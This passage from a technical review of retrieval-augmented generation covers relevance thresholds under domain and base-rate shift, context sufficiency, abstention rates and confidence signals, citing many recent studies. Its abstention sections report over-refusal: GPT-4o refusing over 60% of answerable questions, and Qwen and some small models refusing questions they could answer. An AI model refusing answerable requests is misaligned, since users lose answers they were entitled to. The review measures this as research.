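Both columns use the same model, scale and cutoff. AUROC is also the same, because it compares one relevant passage with one irrelevant passage, regardless of how many there are of each. To get back to 82% in the second collection without losing more relevant passages, the gate would have to pass only 5% of irrelevant passages instead of 30%.

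The invented 30% is close to the rates measured in *GuidedRAG* (2026), which compared ordinary questions with 540 questions about things that don't exist in its data. A similarity cutoff of 0.83 kept most of the passages for the ordinary questions and 19% to 28% of those for the unanswerable ones. The paper calls 0.83 a sensible threshold, but that depends on how often real users ask something the documents can't answer, which the developer has to measure in the live system.

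The base rate of made-up answers can differ widely between domains. In *HalluScan* (2026), models made up 93% of their answers in the scientific domain and 2.5% in the commonsense one. The study tuned thresholds for flagging made-up answers in one domain, tested them in others, and measured success by F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of made-up answers that get a flag. Thresholds from domains with many made-up answers scored 0.82 to 0.85 in other such domains but only 0.06 on commonsense. Flagging every answer would score about 0.96 on the scientific questions and 0.05 on the commonsense ones, so these F1 values reflect the base rates much more than the quality of the detectors. The commonsense figure is also based on only five made-up answers.

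If only the base rate has changed, a developer can correct for it without retraining anything. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) defines this case precisely: the mix of good and bad cases changes, but good cases still look like good cases and bad ones like bad ones. Bayes' rule then adjusts a calibrated probability, and in the odds form that *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) uses, the arithmetic is short. With an old base rate π and a new one π′,

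new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

If a passage had an 80% chance of being relevant when 60% of passages were relevant, its chance falls to 40% when only 20% are. The odds for an average passage drop from 1.5 to 0.25, a factor of six, so this passage's odds drop from 4 to 0.67. A developer who still wants an 80% chance has to require a score of 0.96 on the old scale. This calculation doesn't work on a raw cosine similarity, which isn't a probability.

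The formula requires the new base rate, which usually takes labels to measure. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tests a way to estimate it without labels. The method adjusts the model's probabilities on unlabeled new cases, takes their average as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. In a simulation, the estimate got worse as the probabilities became less calibrated, but it was still far closer to the true base rate than with no correction.

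This all assumes that irrelevant passages look the same as before, which is often untrue in retrieval. If a company starts keeping every year's employee handbook, irrelevant passages become more common and are now near copies of the right one. A threshold that used to pass 30% of irrelevant passages may now pass 80%.

### When the score stops ranking

Rescaling the scores can't fix that, because AUROC depends only on how each good case compares with each bad one. If g is a strictly increasing function, then g(a) > g(b) exactly when a > b, and g(a) = g(b) exactly when a = b, so every comparison comes out the same and AUROC doesn't change.

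Tacheny's S-shaped curve and the base-rate correction are both increasing curves of this kind. They can move a cutoff to the right place, but no cutoff will work well if the top score barely separates good searches from bad ones, as Holdcroft and colleagues found for reasoning questions. The proof assumes a single curve for all cases. With a separate curve for each domain, a good case from one domain may move above a bad case from another, so AUROC over the pooled data can rise even though the ranking within each domain has not improved. A formula that uses new information can also change the ranking.

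However, combining more signals can make a score less reliable on new sources. *RAGScope* (2026) combines several signals to detect hallucinated answers in HaluBench, a collection of 14,900 examples from several sources. When training and test examples came from the same mix of sources, the combination reached an AUROC of 0.879, against 0.761 for a simple score based on the parts of an answer that the passages don't cover. On sources left out of training, the combination averaged 0.466, which is worse than guessing, against 0.644 for the simple score. On one source, RAGTruth, the combination's AUROC was only 0.218. Reversing its ranking would have given 0.782, but a developer without labels from RAGTruth couldn't have known to do that. The paper attributes the poor transfer to training, which picked up links between answer format and correctness that held only within particular sources.

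*FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) tested how well five published hallucination detectors, all of which use signals from inside the language model, transfer between six HaluBench sources. Two transferred fairly well overall. Those that choose which internal parts of the model to use based on a single source did not. Even INTRYGUE, one of the two that transferred, had an AUROC of only 0.38 to 0.41 on DROP, a reading test, because its score runs in the opposite direction there. On FinanceBench, a set of financial questions, no detector got above 0.53. The test sets had only 138 to 166 examples each, so the AUROCs were typically uncertain by about 0.09 either way. The FinanceBench results are poor even allowing for that uncertainty, but small differences in studies of this size are weak evidence.

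A fixed threshold can lose most of its value when the score becomes worse at ranking answers and the task gets harder at the same time. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) set thresholds on grade-school mathematics for scores that predict whether a model's reasoning is correct, then applied them unchanged to six other benchmarks, which gave 72 combinations of model, benchmark and score. Accepted answers exceeded the target error rate in 40 of the 45 combinations where the new task's overall error rate was above the target, and in none of the 27 where it was below. In the typical combination, the error rate among accepted answers was 94% of the rate with no threshold. None of these systems used retrieval, but the same arithmetic would apply if they had.

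### BeliefRAG: one calibration, six datasets

In RAG itself, Pu (2026), in *BELIEFRAG*, tested a single calibrated threshold across datasets. BeliefRAG is a system for questions that may take several searches. After each search, a language model acting as a verifier reads the passages and gives four ratings from 0 to 1: how well they support a complete answer, how much they conflict, how much of the needed information is missing (the gap), and how uncertain a careful reader would be. The system itself computes three more numbers, for relevance, novelty and cost. A formula turns all seven into an answerability score, which estimates the chance that the model would now answer correctly:

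p = σ(0.65 + 0.53 × support − 0.54 × gap − 0.48 × uncertainty + 0.08 × relevance + 0.06 × novelty − 0.004 × cost)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). The system answers when p is at least 0.50. Otherwise it searches again, rewords the query or gives up.

Pu fitted the weights on 300 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and used another 156 to choose between versions. He then applied the formula unchanged to six datasets, with 100 questions from each. Calibration reduced the largest gap between the datasets' median answerability scores from 0.352 to 0.048. Without it, one cutoff would have been strict on some datasets and lax on others.

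This is the best evidence that a threshold for RAG can carry over to related data, but the improvement looks larger than it is. All seven inputs lie between 0 and 1, so with the published weights the calibrated score must fall between about 0.41 and 0.79. Limiting scores to such a narrow range brings the medians closer together by itself. Similar medians also aren't quite the right goal. BeliefRAG's answers scored 0.41 for overlap with the reference answers on PopQA and 0.77 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so a score that gave the chance of a correct answer should be clearly higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

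The verifier's ratings for support, gap and uncertainty each carry about six times as much weight as relevance, the only input that comes from the search scores. A developer who calibrates a threshold on cosine similarity therefore shouldn't expect the same stability.

Pu then applied the formula to RGB, a benchmark that uses snippets from web pages. The average AUROC fell from 0.775 on the Wikipedia datasets to 0.651. Since AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff, Pu attributes the drop to weaker signals and not only to a misplaced threshold. New weights might recover some of the loss, because they can rank the cases differently, but fitting them would require labeled web data.

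One of Pu's worked examples shows that the answerability score can rise without better evidence. The question asks which English group a drummer belonged to, and the answer is the Beatles. The first search found a page that named Ringo Starr, and the system scored answerability at 0.49, just under the cutoff. The next search returned three passages that mentioned neither Starr nor the Beatles, but the score rose to 0.53, and the model gave the right answer from memory. This is a success by Pu's definition, because answerability predicts whether the model will be right, with or without sufficient passages. The model could not have relied on memory for a question about last month's policy change.

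RGB also includes passages planted to support a false answer. BeliefRAG gave the false answer on 25% of these questions, compared with 35% to 41% for the other systems, and recovered the true answer on 30%. Irrelevant passages did far less harm. When unrelated text replaced 80% of the passages, accuracy was 87%, three points below normal. If the planted-evidence test also had 100 questions, the 25% is uncertain by about eight points either way, and some of the lead over the best competitor could be due to chance.

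The conflict rating in the answerability formula doesn't explain that lead, because its fitted weight is exactly zero. The HotpotQA passages almost never contradicted one another, so they gave the fit no basis for weighting conflict. BeliefRAG responds to contradictions only because Pu added a separate rule that starts a correction when the conflict rating reaches 0.50. The rating reached that threshold in 72% of the cases with planted evidence and 8% of ordinary ones. A gate calibrated on clean data can be expected to miss other problems absent from that data for the same reason.

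The complete system had a mean answer-overlap score of 0.572, compared with 0.555 for a system that always runs a fixed series of searches, and it used 39% fewer tokens. It did worse on two of the six datasets. When Pu shuffled the answerability scores between similar situations, accuracy on the multi-step questions fell from 68.5% to 65.0%, so the threshold did contribute. Even in this study, which used one calibration for several datasets, he fitted the formula again for a second language model, using the same 456 HotpotQA questions.

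### What a new domain costs in labels

Cohere's *Best Practices for using Rerank* describes the quickest way to set a threshold for a new domain. The developer collects 30 to 50 typical questions, pairs each with a document that is only just relevant, and uses the average score of these pairs as a reference for the threshold. This takes perhaps an afternoon and deals with scale shift. It can't detect a base-rate shift or a loss of ranking, because it includes neither clearly bad documents nor final answers. Cohere also warns that scores depend on the question, so an average may hide a wide spread.

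A more careful calibration needs real questions from the domain, the system's answers, someone who can mark each answer right or wrong, and a second labeled set to check the chosen cutoff. *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* (Loghmani, 2026) describes a similar procedure for healthcare documents, though it is for deciding where to split a document rather than when to answer. The procedure uses 20 to 50 documents, two people who must agree closely on the labels, and 10 to 20 further documents for the check. Loghmani would repeat it for every combination of embedding model and domain.

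Labels from a neighboring domain are a risky substitute for labels from the target domain. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to calibrate language models' estimates of their own correctness, then applied a cutoff of 0.75 to PopQA. This worked worse than telling the models to reply with an answer or "I abstain". *Pause and Reflect* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, found that calibrating on an easier dataset led some models to answer too often on a harder one, with error rates several times the target. Using 25 labeled questions from the harder dataset brought the errors back under control in every case, but the models then answered fewer questions.

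Twenty-five labels can be enough to adjust a cutoff, but they rarely improve a ranking. When *RAGScope* trained its combination of signals only on labels from the new source, 25 labels gave an AUROC of 0.639, about the same as the untrained score's 0.644. The AUROC rose to 0.665 with 50 labels and 0.685 with 200. The paper recommends untrained signals for a source with no labels, and a trained gate only after it has been fitted and checked on the source where it will be used.

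Promising a particular error rate takes more labeled answers. Suppose a developer wants to be 90% sure that at most 10% of the answers a gate passes are wrong. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of seeing m right answers in a row would be 0.9^m, which first drops below 10% at m = 22. So 22 passed answers without a mistake are enough, and one mistake raises the number to 38. This holds only for one cutoff chosen in advance. If a developer tries 20 cutoffs on the same labels, any of them could meet the target by luck. Balaji applies a standard correction for this and puts the minimum at 51 passed answers without a mistake, or 104 for a target of 5%. Only passed answers count, so if the gate passes one question in five, getting 51 takes about 255 labeled answers.

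The number of labels a gate needs also depends on how well its score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Balaji simulated a system that gets 16% of its answers wrong and needs a gate to bring that down to 12%. With an AUROC of 0.76, about 200 labeled problems were enough to find an acceptable cutoff most of the time, and about 500 were enough for the gate to pass half the answers. With an AUROC of 0.66, even 3,000 weren't enough to pass half. BeliefRAG's score had an AUROC of 0.775 on Wikipedia and 0.651 on web snippets. The simulation is only a rough guide to a real RAG system, but it suggests that a few hundred labels could make a gate useful on Wikipedia, while thousands might still leave it nearly useless on web snippets.

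## Can retrieved text make a model confidently wrong?

When a gate lets a bad passage through, the model may ignore it, decline to answer, or give a confident wrong answer based on it. The gate would hardly be needed if the model always declined when its passages were inadequate. In most tests, retrieval reduces wrong answers overall. But on-topic passages that lack the answer or contain a false one also cause some wrong answers that the model wouldn't have given without them.

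### What counts as enough

*Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2024) defines passages as sufficient context for a question if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in them.

The definition doesn't depend on the true answer, so a false passage can be sufficient. For example, a page that wrongly puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome is sufficient for the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?"

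The reader may combine facts from several passages but may not assume a connection that the passages don't state. If the passages state only that Ali lives in Paris, they are insufficient to answer which country he lives in, because he could live in Paris, Texas. They become sufficient if they also state that he took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. Passages that contradict each other are insufficient unless they also show which one applies.

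The team used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, to label thousands of cases, giving it instructions and one worked example. Its labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases, though with so few cases the true rate could be about five points higher or lower. Checking whether the passages contained the right answer matched the human labels in 81% of cases, but that method requires knowing the answer in advance.

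Such ratings get harder when the sufficient and insufficient cases look alike. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) built pairs of similar cases, for instance by replacing one needed passage with a related one. A frontier model asked about sufficiency ranked the sufficient case above its partner 78.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their own scorer, which combines three signals from small local models, reached 83.7% and took 0.04 seconds per question. They also show that an easy test can make a weak method look accurate. Counting the words that a question shares with a passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones 99.3% of the time. The figure fell to 57.3% when people had written the unanswerable questions about the same passage.

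### What models did with too little

Joren and colleagues ran five models from 2024 on the human-labeled questions. The passages were sufficient for 63 of them and insufficient for 52.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
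| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

All five models declined to answer at least half the time when the passages were insufficient, so they could detect missing information to some degree. But when Gemini 1.5 Pro answered anyway, it was wrong about four times in five.

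The same models did much better on three larger sets of questions: FreshQA, about facts that change over time, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which need several facts combined. Joren and colleagues report that leading models were right in 35% to 62% of the cases the paper's rater had labeled insufficient, though Gemma was right in only 7% on FreshQA and 10% on MuSiQue. They think the models mostly knew these answers from training. Models can also guess the answers to some questions, such as those with a yes or no answer. A model is unlikely to do as well on questions about a company's internal documents, which it never saw in training.

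These right answers are the reason not to gate on sufficiency alone. On the 115 questions, a gate that perfectly identified sufficient passages would have removed 21 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 30 wrong answers and 5 of its 58 right ones, a trade most developers would accept. For GPT-4o, it would have removed 8 of 16 wrong answers and 12 of 64 right ones. On HotpotQA, where GPT-4o was right in 59.5% of the insufficient cases, the gate would have removed more right answers than wrong ones.

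Joren and colleagues therefore combined two signals: a yes-or-no rating of whether the retrieved text is sufficient, this time from a cheaper model called FLAMe, and the answering model's estimate of the chance that its answer is right. A logistic regression, a simple formula fitted to labeled examples, turns the two into a score, and the system declines to answer when the score falls below a threshold.

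Adding the sufficiency signal to self-rated confidence raised selective accuracy by over 10 points for Gemma on HotpotQA at the strictest thresholds. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same questions, it added over 5 points when the model answered about 70% of them. On MuSiQue, where Gemma got only 18.4% right overall, the fitted weight on sufficiency was zero and accuracy did not improve.

### Does retrieval add wrong answers overall?

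The paper's best-known result is that models decline to answer less often when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o's rate barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may make a model more confident.

A fall in abstention isn't necessarily bad, though, because retrieval is meant to help the model answer. The paper links Gemini's 100% abstention rate to FreshQA, where a model without passages has good reason to decline. The rater judged the passages sufficient for 77.4% of those questions, so a system that relied only on its passages should decline about 23%. Gemini's rate of 18.6% isn't far below that.

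A better test is whether adding retrieved passages raises the share of wrong answers. The paper's section on fine-tuning includes results for two small models before fine-tuning, on 500 questions from each set. Each cell gives the result without passages, then with them.

| Model and questions | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MuSiQue | 2.8% → 19.6% | 76.4% → 53.6% | 20.8% → 26.8% |
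| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 18.8% → 36.8% | 57.0% → 40.4% | 24.2% → 22.8% |
| Mistral 7B, MuSiQue | 6.6% → 28.8% | 29.8% → 11.8% | 63.6% → 59.4% |
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 32.0% → 46.6% | 7.6% → 9.2% | 60.4% → 44.2% |

The share of wrong answers rose in one pair and fell in three, although Llama's fall on HotpotQA was only seven questions. In the pair where it rose, Llama gave 84 more right answers and 30 more wrong ones with passages than without them. The extra right answers would justify the extra wrong ones in a trivia game, but possibly not in a pharmacy, where a wrong answer could do serious harm. These results don't support the paper's general statement that models more often give a wrong answer instead of abstaining when they use retrieval.

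Chen and colleagues cite Joren and colleagues for a larger increase in wrong answers, from 10.2% without passages to 66.1% with insufficient ones. But in the original charts, the 10.2% covers all questions, while the 66.1% covers only those for which the search returned insufficient passages. Those questions are probably harder, so the passages may not have caused the whole difference.

The team tried to teach both small models to decline by fine-tuning them on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a fifth of the answers. One version made this replacement only where the passages were insufficient to answer the question. The fine-tuned models declined less often than the originals did with the same passages, and at least 31% of their responses were wrong.

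Retrieval also helps newer models overall but hurts them in some areas. In *HalluHard* (2026), a test built from long conversations, web search cut the average hallucination rate of GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode from 53.8% to 38.2%, and that of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%. But the rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on legal cases (33.5% to 35.6%) and for Claude on coding (25.7% to 29.0%).

An average can also hide errors that retrieval adds. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) counted these errors on medical exam questions. On MedQA, retrieved passages corrected 23 answers and made 17 correct answers wrong, so accuracy rose by 2.4 points. On the harder MedXpertQA, they corrected 66 answers and made 13 correct ones wrong.

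### Do newer models decline when they should?

Chen and colleagues told 12 open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. Depending on the model, they still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of 300 such cases. The two most cautious, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, also refused 18.3% and 27.0% of the questions that the documents did answer.

Larger models show the same tradeoff. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took passages that supported an answer and introduced a flaw, such as a missing fact or a contradiction. Claude 4 Sonnet refused correctly in 73.0% of cases with a single document but only 36.1% with several. A refusal counted as correct only if the model also named the right kind of flaw, so Claude probably refused more often than these figures show. GPT-4o missed few of the single-document flaws, but it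 refused over 60% of the answerable questions. When asked to rate their confidence, the models gave the maximum rating to over 73% of responses, though only 40% to 69% were right.

Commercial services differ just as much. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested three of them with questions their documents couldn't answer. Google's Gemini service answered in 53 of 54 trials, OpenAI's in 12 and CustomGPT.ai's in 9.

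Search can also lead a model to answer a question that has no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. Half the questions were unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup or how many eggs tigers lay. With search, average accuracy on the answerable half rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but correct abstention on the other half fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B. The other eight dropped by an average of only about 2.5 points, and abstention didn't fall for Kimi-K2, one of the largest. Abstention improved when the search results indicated that the question had no answer.

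The closest evidence for the strongest models of 2026 measures accuracy, not confidence. *VELD-QA* (2026) tests models on questions about page images from long documents, giving them either the right pages or the top three search results. With search results, GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models scored 1.9 to 4.2 points lower when the search had found every needed page and 35 to 39 points lower when it had missed one. Some of the larger drop may come from abstentions, which would be the right behavior, but either way these models depend heavily on retrieval.

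Retrieved results that contain every page a model needs can still mislead it if they also include other pages. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points even with every needed page present. In 87% of such errors by the two Gemini models tested, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it.

### True passages that don't apply

Passages about the right subject but the wrong year, place or person are the hardest for an embedding model to reject. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such passages in *MisleadQA*, using 959 multiple-choice questions that include an option for insufficient information. A question might ask for California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015. One passage gives the right amount. A second, true but out of scope, gives the amount for 2016. A third falsely gives the 2016 amount as the one for 2015. The second and third passages point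 to the same wrong answer, so the team could compare their effects directly.

They tested six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, counting only questions that each model had answered correctly without any passage. The models switched to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time when given only the out-of-scope passage, and 75.4% of the time when given only the false one. Adding the right passage cut these rates to 0.9% and 21.0%. For false passages, the error rate was 38.1% when the false passage came before the right one and 3.9% when it came after. Pu's test of BeliefRAG with planted false evidence produced similar error rates.

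Part of the problem is that models often fail to detect when a passage is out of scope. When asked directly whether an out-of-scope passage applied to the question, they classified only 62.4% correctly, though every passage stated its year, place or subject. Even when they classified a passage correctly, they chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time.

Instructing models to use only applicable passages, and otherwise to decline, roughly halved the errors from out-of-scope passages, mainly because the models declined far more often. The instruction also lowered accuracy even when the right passage was present. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), Setiawan (2026) found that telling small models to abstain works well when evidence is missing but not when it is misleading.

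A model's tendency to trust retrieved passages also produces the benefits of retrieval. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) studied a system that retrieves similar past reports to help it draft chest X-ray reports. When the past reports matched the patient's condition, its clinical accuracy score doubled from 0.201 to 0.402. When they didn't match, the score fell to 0.043. The drafts shared findings with the retrieved reports in 91% of the matching cases and all of the mismatched ones, so the system copied about as readily whether or not the reports matched.

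### What passages do to confidence

A wrong answer does less damage if the model states low confidence in it. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to give a percentage confidence with each answer. To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. A model that always states 95% and is right 55% of the time has an ECE of 0.40. With three passages from an ordinary Wikipedia search, the models' average ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.58.

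To find out why, the team gave two of the models a passage with the right answer and two more passages of a single kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the extra passages to the team's specifications.

- Counterfactual passages, which support a wrong answer, did the most damage. ECE rose by 31.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 35.1% for a DeepSeek model of the same size (apparently percentage points). Average confidence stayed about the same while the answers got worse.
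- Related passages that lack the answer made the models more confident on average, and their confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.
- Irrelevant passages also raised confidence. They reduced AUROC by 8.6% and 15.7%, more than the related passages did.

The last result is surprising because irrelevant text should not make a model more confident. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models treat more text as more evidence.

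They then fine-tuned the models on about 2,000 examples of ignoring irrelevant passages and relying on the model's own knowledge when no passage helps or when passages contradict each other. This lowered average ECE by about 0.11, to between 0.26 and 0.34, which is still above 0.25, the level beyond which the paper considers calibration unsatisfactory. The rule about contradictions is also a poor fit for many RAG systems. If an old and a new policy disagree, the model should compare their dates or decline to answer, because it can't know the new policy from its training.

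But adding bad passages to a good one doesn't always ruin calibration. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* They used simple factual questions and measured confidence mainly by how often 16 sampled answers agreed. They scored calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

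| Passages | Brier score, Llama on English questions | Brier score, Qwen on Chinese questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| 10 without the answer | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| 1 with the answer, 9 without | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| 1 with the answer, 19 without | 0.028 | 0.075 |

One useful passage made both models much better calibrated, even when mixed with 19 useless ones. Several differences between the two studies might explain why their results disagree. Liu and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, while this study inferred it from agreement between samples, and none of its useless passages was written to support a wrong answer. The Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right with high confidence, and one useful passage raised Qwen's accuracy to 86%.

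Zhou and colleagues call the other passages irrelevant, but they used search and reranking to select passages that resembled the question, so many would probably pass a similarity gate. When given ten of these passages and no useful ones, the models became strongly overconfident. But Qwen's refusal rate also rose, from 2.7% to 36.3%. It refused over a third of the questions it should have been able to answer from memory, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer fell from 41% to 17%.

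The fall in abstention that Joren and colleagues found is compatible with this result because the models abstained at very different rates without passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined most questions, so its rate could fall a long way, whereas Qwen declined almost none. Useless passages can therefore push abstention in either direction. Qwen's extra refusals did little good, because many were for questions it could have answered.

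In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) varied the share of false passages given to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. The models answered 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions, with three passages each time. The override rate is the share of questions that a model got right without passages but wrong with them.

| False passages out of three | Override rate, GPT-4o | Override rate, Llama 3.1 8B |
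|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

GPT-4o answered 74 questions correctly without any passages. It got 28 of those wrong when given three clean passages and 42 wrong when given three false ones, so replacing the clean passages with false ones added only 14 errors. The clean passages came from a keyword search of Wikipedia, and nobody checked that they contained enough information to answer the questions. An answer also counted as wrong if it just left out the right fact.

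The study's confidence ratings help explain GPT-4o's 28 wrong answers with clean passages. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of each answer as hedged (0), neutral (1) or assertive (2). Confidence inflation is the average rating of wrong answers in one condition minus the average for wrong answers with clean passages. For GPT-4o, it was 1.165 with one false passage and 1.607 with three. Since no average can exceed 2, the wrong answers with clean passages must have averaged below 0.4, so at least 17 of the 28 were hedged. Clean passages therefore mostly made GPT-4o hesitant about things it knew, while false passages made it assert things that weren't true. A user would treat these two failures very differently, but the override rate doesn't distinguish between them. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the study used 100 questions, two older models and hand ratings of tone.

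Retrieving passages that contain only some of the needed facts might be worse than retrieving none. *Anchored Confabulation* (Lathkar, 2026) reports that giving a model one of the three facts it needed made it more confident when wrong. However, the effect was small, the measure was indirect, and the test had only 160 questions.

### What gets past the gate

A similarity gate is best at removing passages unrelated to the question. These passages often do little harm to accuracy, as BeliefRAG's results showed, though they can still inflate confidence. The insufficient passages that pass are the ones closest to the question, such as the adult section of the right drug's leaflet or the parental leave policy for the wrong year. *MisleadQA* shows that passages like these can change even answers that a model gets right without retrieval.

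A gate can therefore leave users with more wrong answers than they would get without retrieval. Suppose people ask 100 questions that a company's documents can't answer, and the model alone would decline 80 and get 20 wrong. A similarity gate blocks the 30 searches with plainly off-topic results, and the system declines those questions. The other 70 searches return passages on the right subject. If the model declines only half of those 70 questions, the system gives 35 wrong answers, 15 more than the model alone. Retrieval may still be worth having for the questions the documents do answer, but a developer who tests only on those questions would never see the problem.

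Checking sufficiency addresses this directly, since a passage about 2016 doesn't contain the answer for 2015. But the check has to recognize near misses, and a frontier model scored only 78.4% on matched pairs. The check also doesn't protect against a false passage that nothing contradicts, because such a passage counts as sufficient.

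## Can the model's own confidence serve as the gate?

A sufficiency check tests only the retrieved passages. Confidence signals from the answering model are closer to what users care about, which is whether the answer is right. They usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than raw retrieval scores do, but they're least reliable when the passages mislead the model.

### Five ways to measure confidence

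A language model writes an answer one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token. *CalibraRL* (2026), a method for training models to decline when unsure, uses the mean probability of the answer's tokens as confidence. If an answer has four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the mean is 0.73. Many other methods use the geometric mean, here 0.62, which a single unlikely token lowers more. Perplexity, another common measure, is 1 divided by the geometric mean. These measures require almost no extra computation, though some commercial services don't provide the token probabilities. They also reflect confidence in the wording, not just the facts. A correct but unusual surname can have a low probability, and so can "14 weeks" if the model was about as likely to write "fourteen weeks".

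A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model, but the percentages tend to be inflated when the prompt contains extra passages. In a variant called p(true), the developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether it's true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score.

Agreement is a third signal. The system samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups:

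H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of samples in group k. If eight of ten samples mean 14 weeks and two mean 16, H is 0.50. If all ten mean the same, H is 0. This is the simplest form of semantic entropy, and it solves the problem of "14" and "fourteen". But the system has to generate all those answers and then compare them, which for ten answers can mean 45 pairs.

The other two signals need training data. One is a classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. The other is a small separate model that predicts how useful each passage will be to the answering model.

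| Signal | Extra work per question | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost none | A model that reveals them |
| Stated confidence | At most one more call | Any model |
| p(true) | One more call, often with a long prompt and sampled answers | Token probabilities |
| Agreement | Typically 3 to 10 answers, plus comparisons | Any model |
| Internal activations | Another pass through the model | The model's weights and labeled answers |
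| Passage usefulness | One run of a small model per passage | Labeled questions |

### A gate on internal activations

*Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla et al., 2025) describes a gate that researchers at the bank Capital One built for customer-support staff, who search about 8,500 internal documents. After Llama 3.1 8B writes an answer, the system runs the question, passages and answer through the model again. A small neural network, trained on answers that subject experts had reviewed, reads the activations for the answer's tokens in order and outputs a confidence score.

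The score had an AUROC of 0.772 for predicting whether an answer was right, compared with 0.663 for token probabilities and 0.590 for an off-the-shelf model that compares the answer with the passages. The team argues that converting activations into token probabilities throws away information, but the token-probability method also didn't learn from the bank's labels, which could explain part of the gap.

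The published rates imply roughly these results for every 1,000 answers.

| Cutoff | Answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Wrong answers shown by a random gate of the same size | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 856 | 51 | 86 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 701 | 35 | 70 | 234 |
| 0.9 | 480 | 14 | 48 | 434 |

The lowest cutoff removes about half of the wrong answers and loses two right answers for each wrong one it removes. Raising the cutoff to 0.5 loses roughly nine more right answers for each additional wrong one it removes.

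Reading a middle layer instead of the last one cut the average delay from 206 to 127 milliseconds without hurting precision. But the classifier works only for the model it was built on, so a developer who changes models has to retrain it. Huang and colleagues also assumed that retrieval had succeeded, although their search found the right document among the top ten only 84% of the time. Their results therefore don't measure how well the gate catches answers based on bad passages.

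### How confidence should respond to a passage

A useful confidence signal should rise when a passage supports the answer and fall when a passage contradicts it. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) turns this idea into five axioms. Each compares the model's uncertainty when it answers with a passage and without one.

| Axiom | Answer | Passage | Uncertainty should |
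|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays the same | Supports it | Fall |
| 2 | Stays the same | Contradicts it | Rise |
| 3 | Changes | Contradicts the old answer, supports the new one | Fall |
| 4 | Changes | Supports the old answer, contradicts the new one | Rise |
| 5 | Stays the same | Has nothing to do with it | Stay about the same |

Suppose a user asks a model to name Manchester United's stadium. If the model first answers "Wembley Stadium" and switches to "Old Trafford" after reading a passage that names Old Trafford, axiom 3 requires its uncertainty to fall. If it still answers "Wembley Stadium" after reading the passage, axiom 2 requires its uncertainty to rise.

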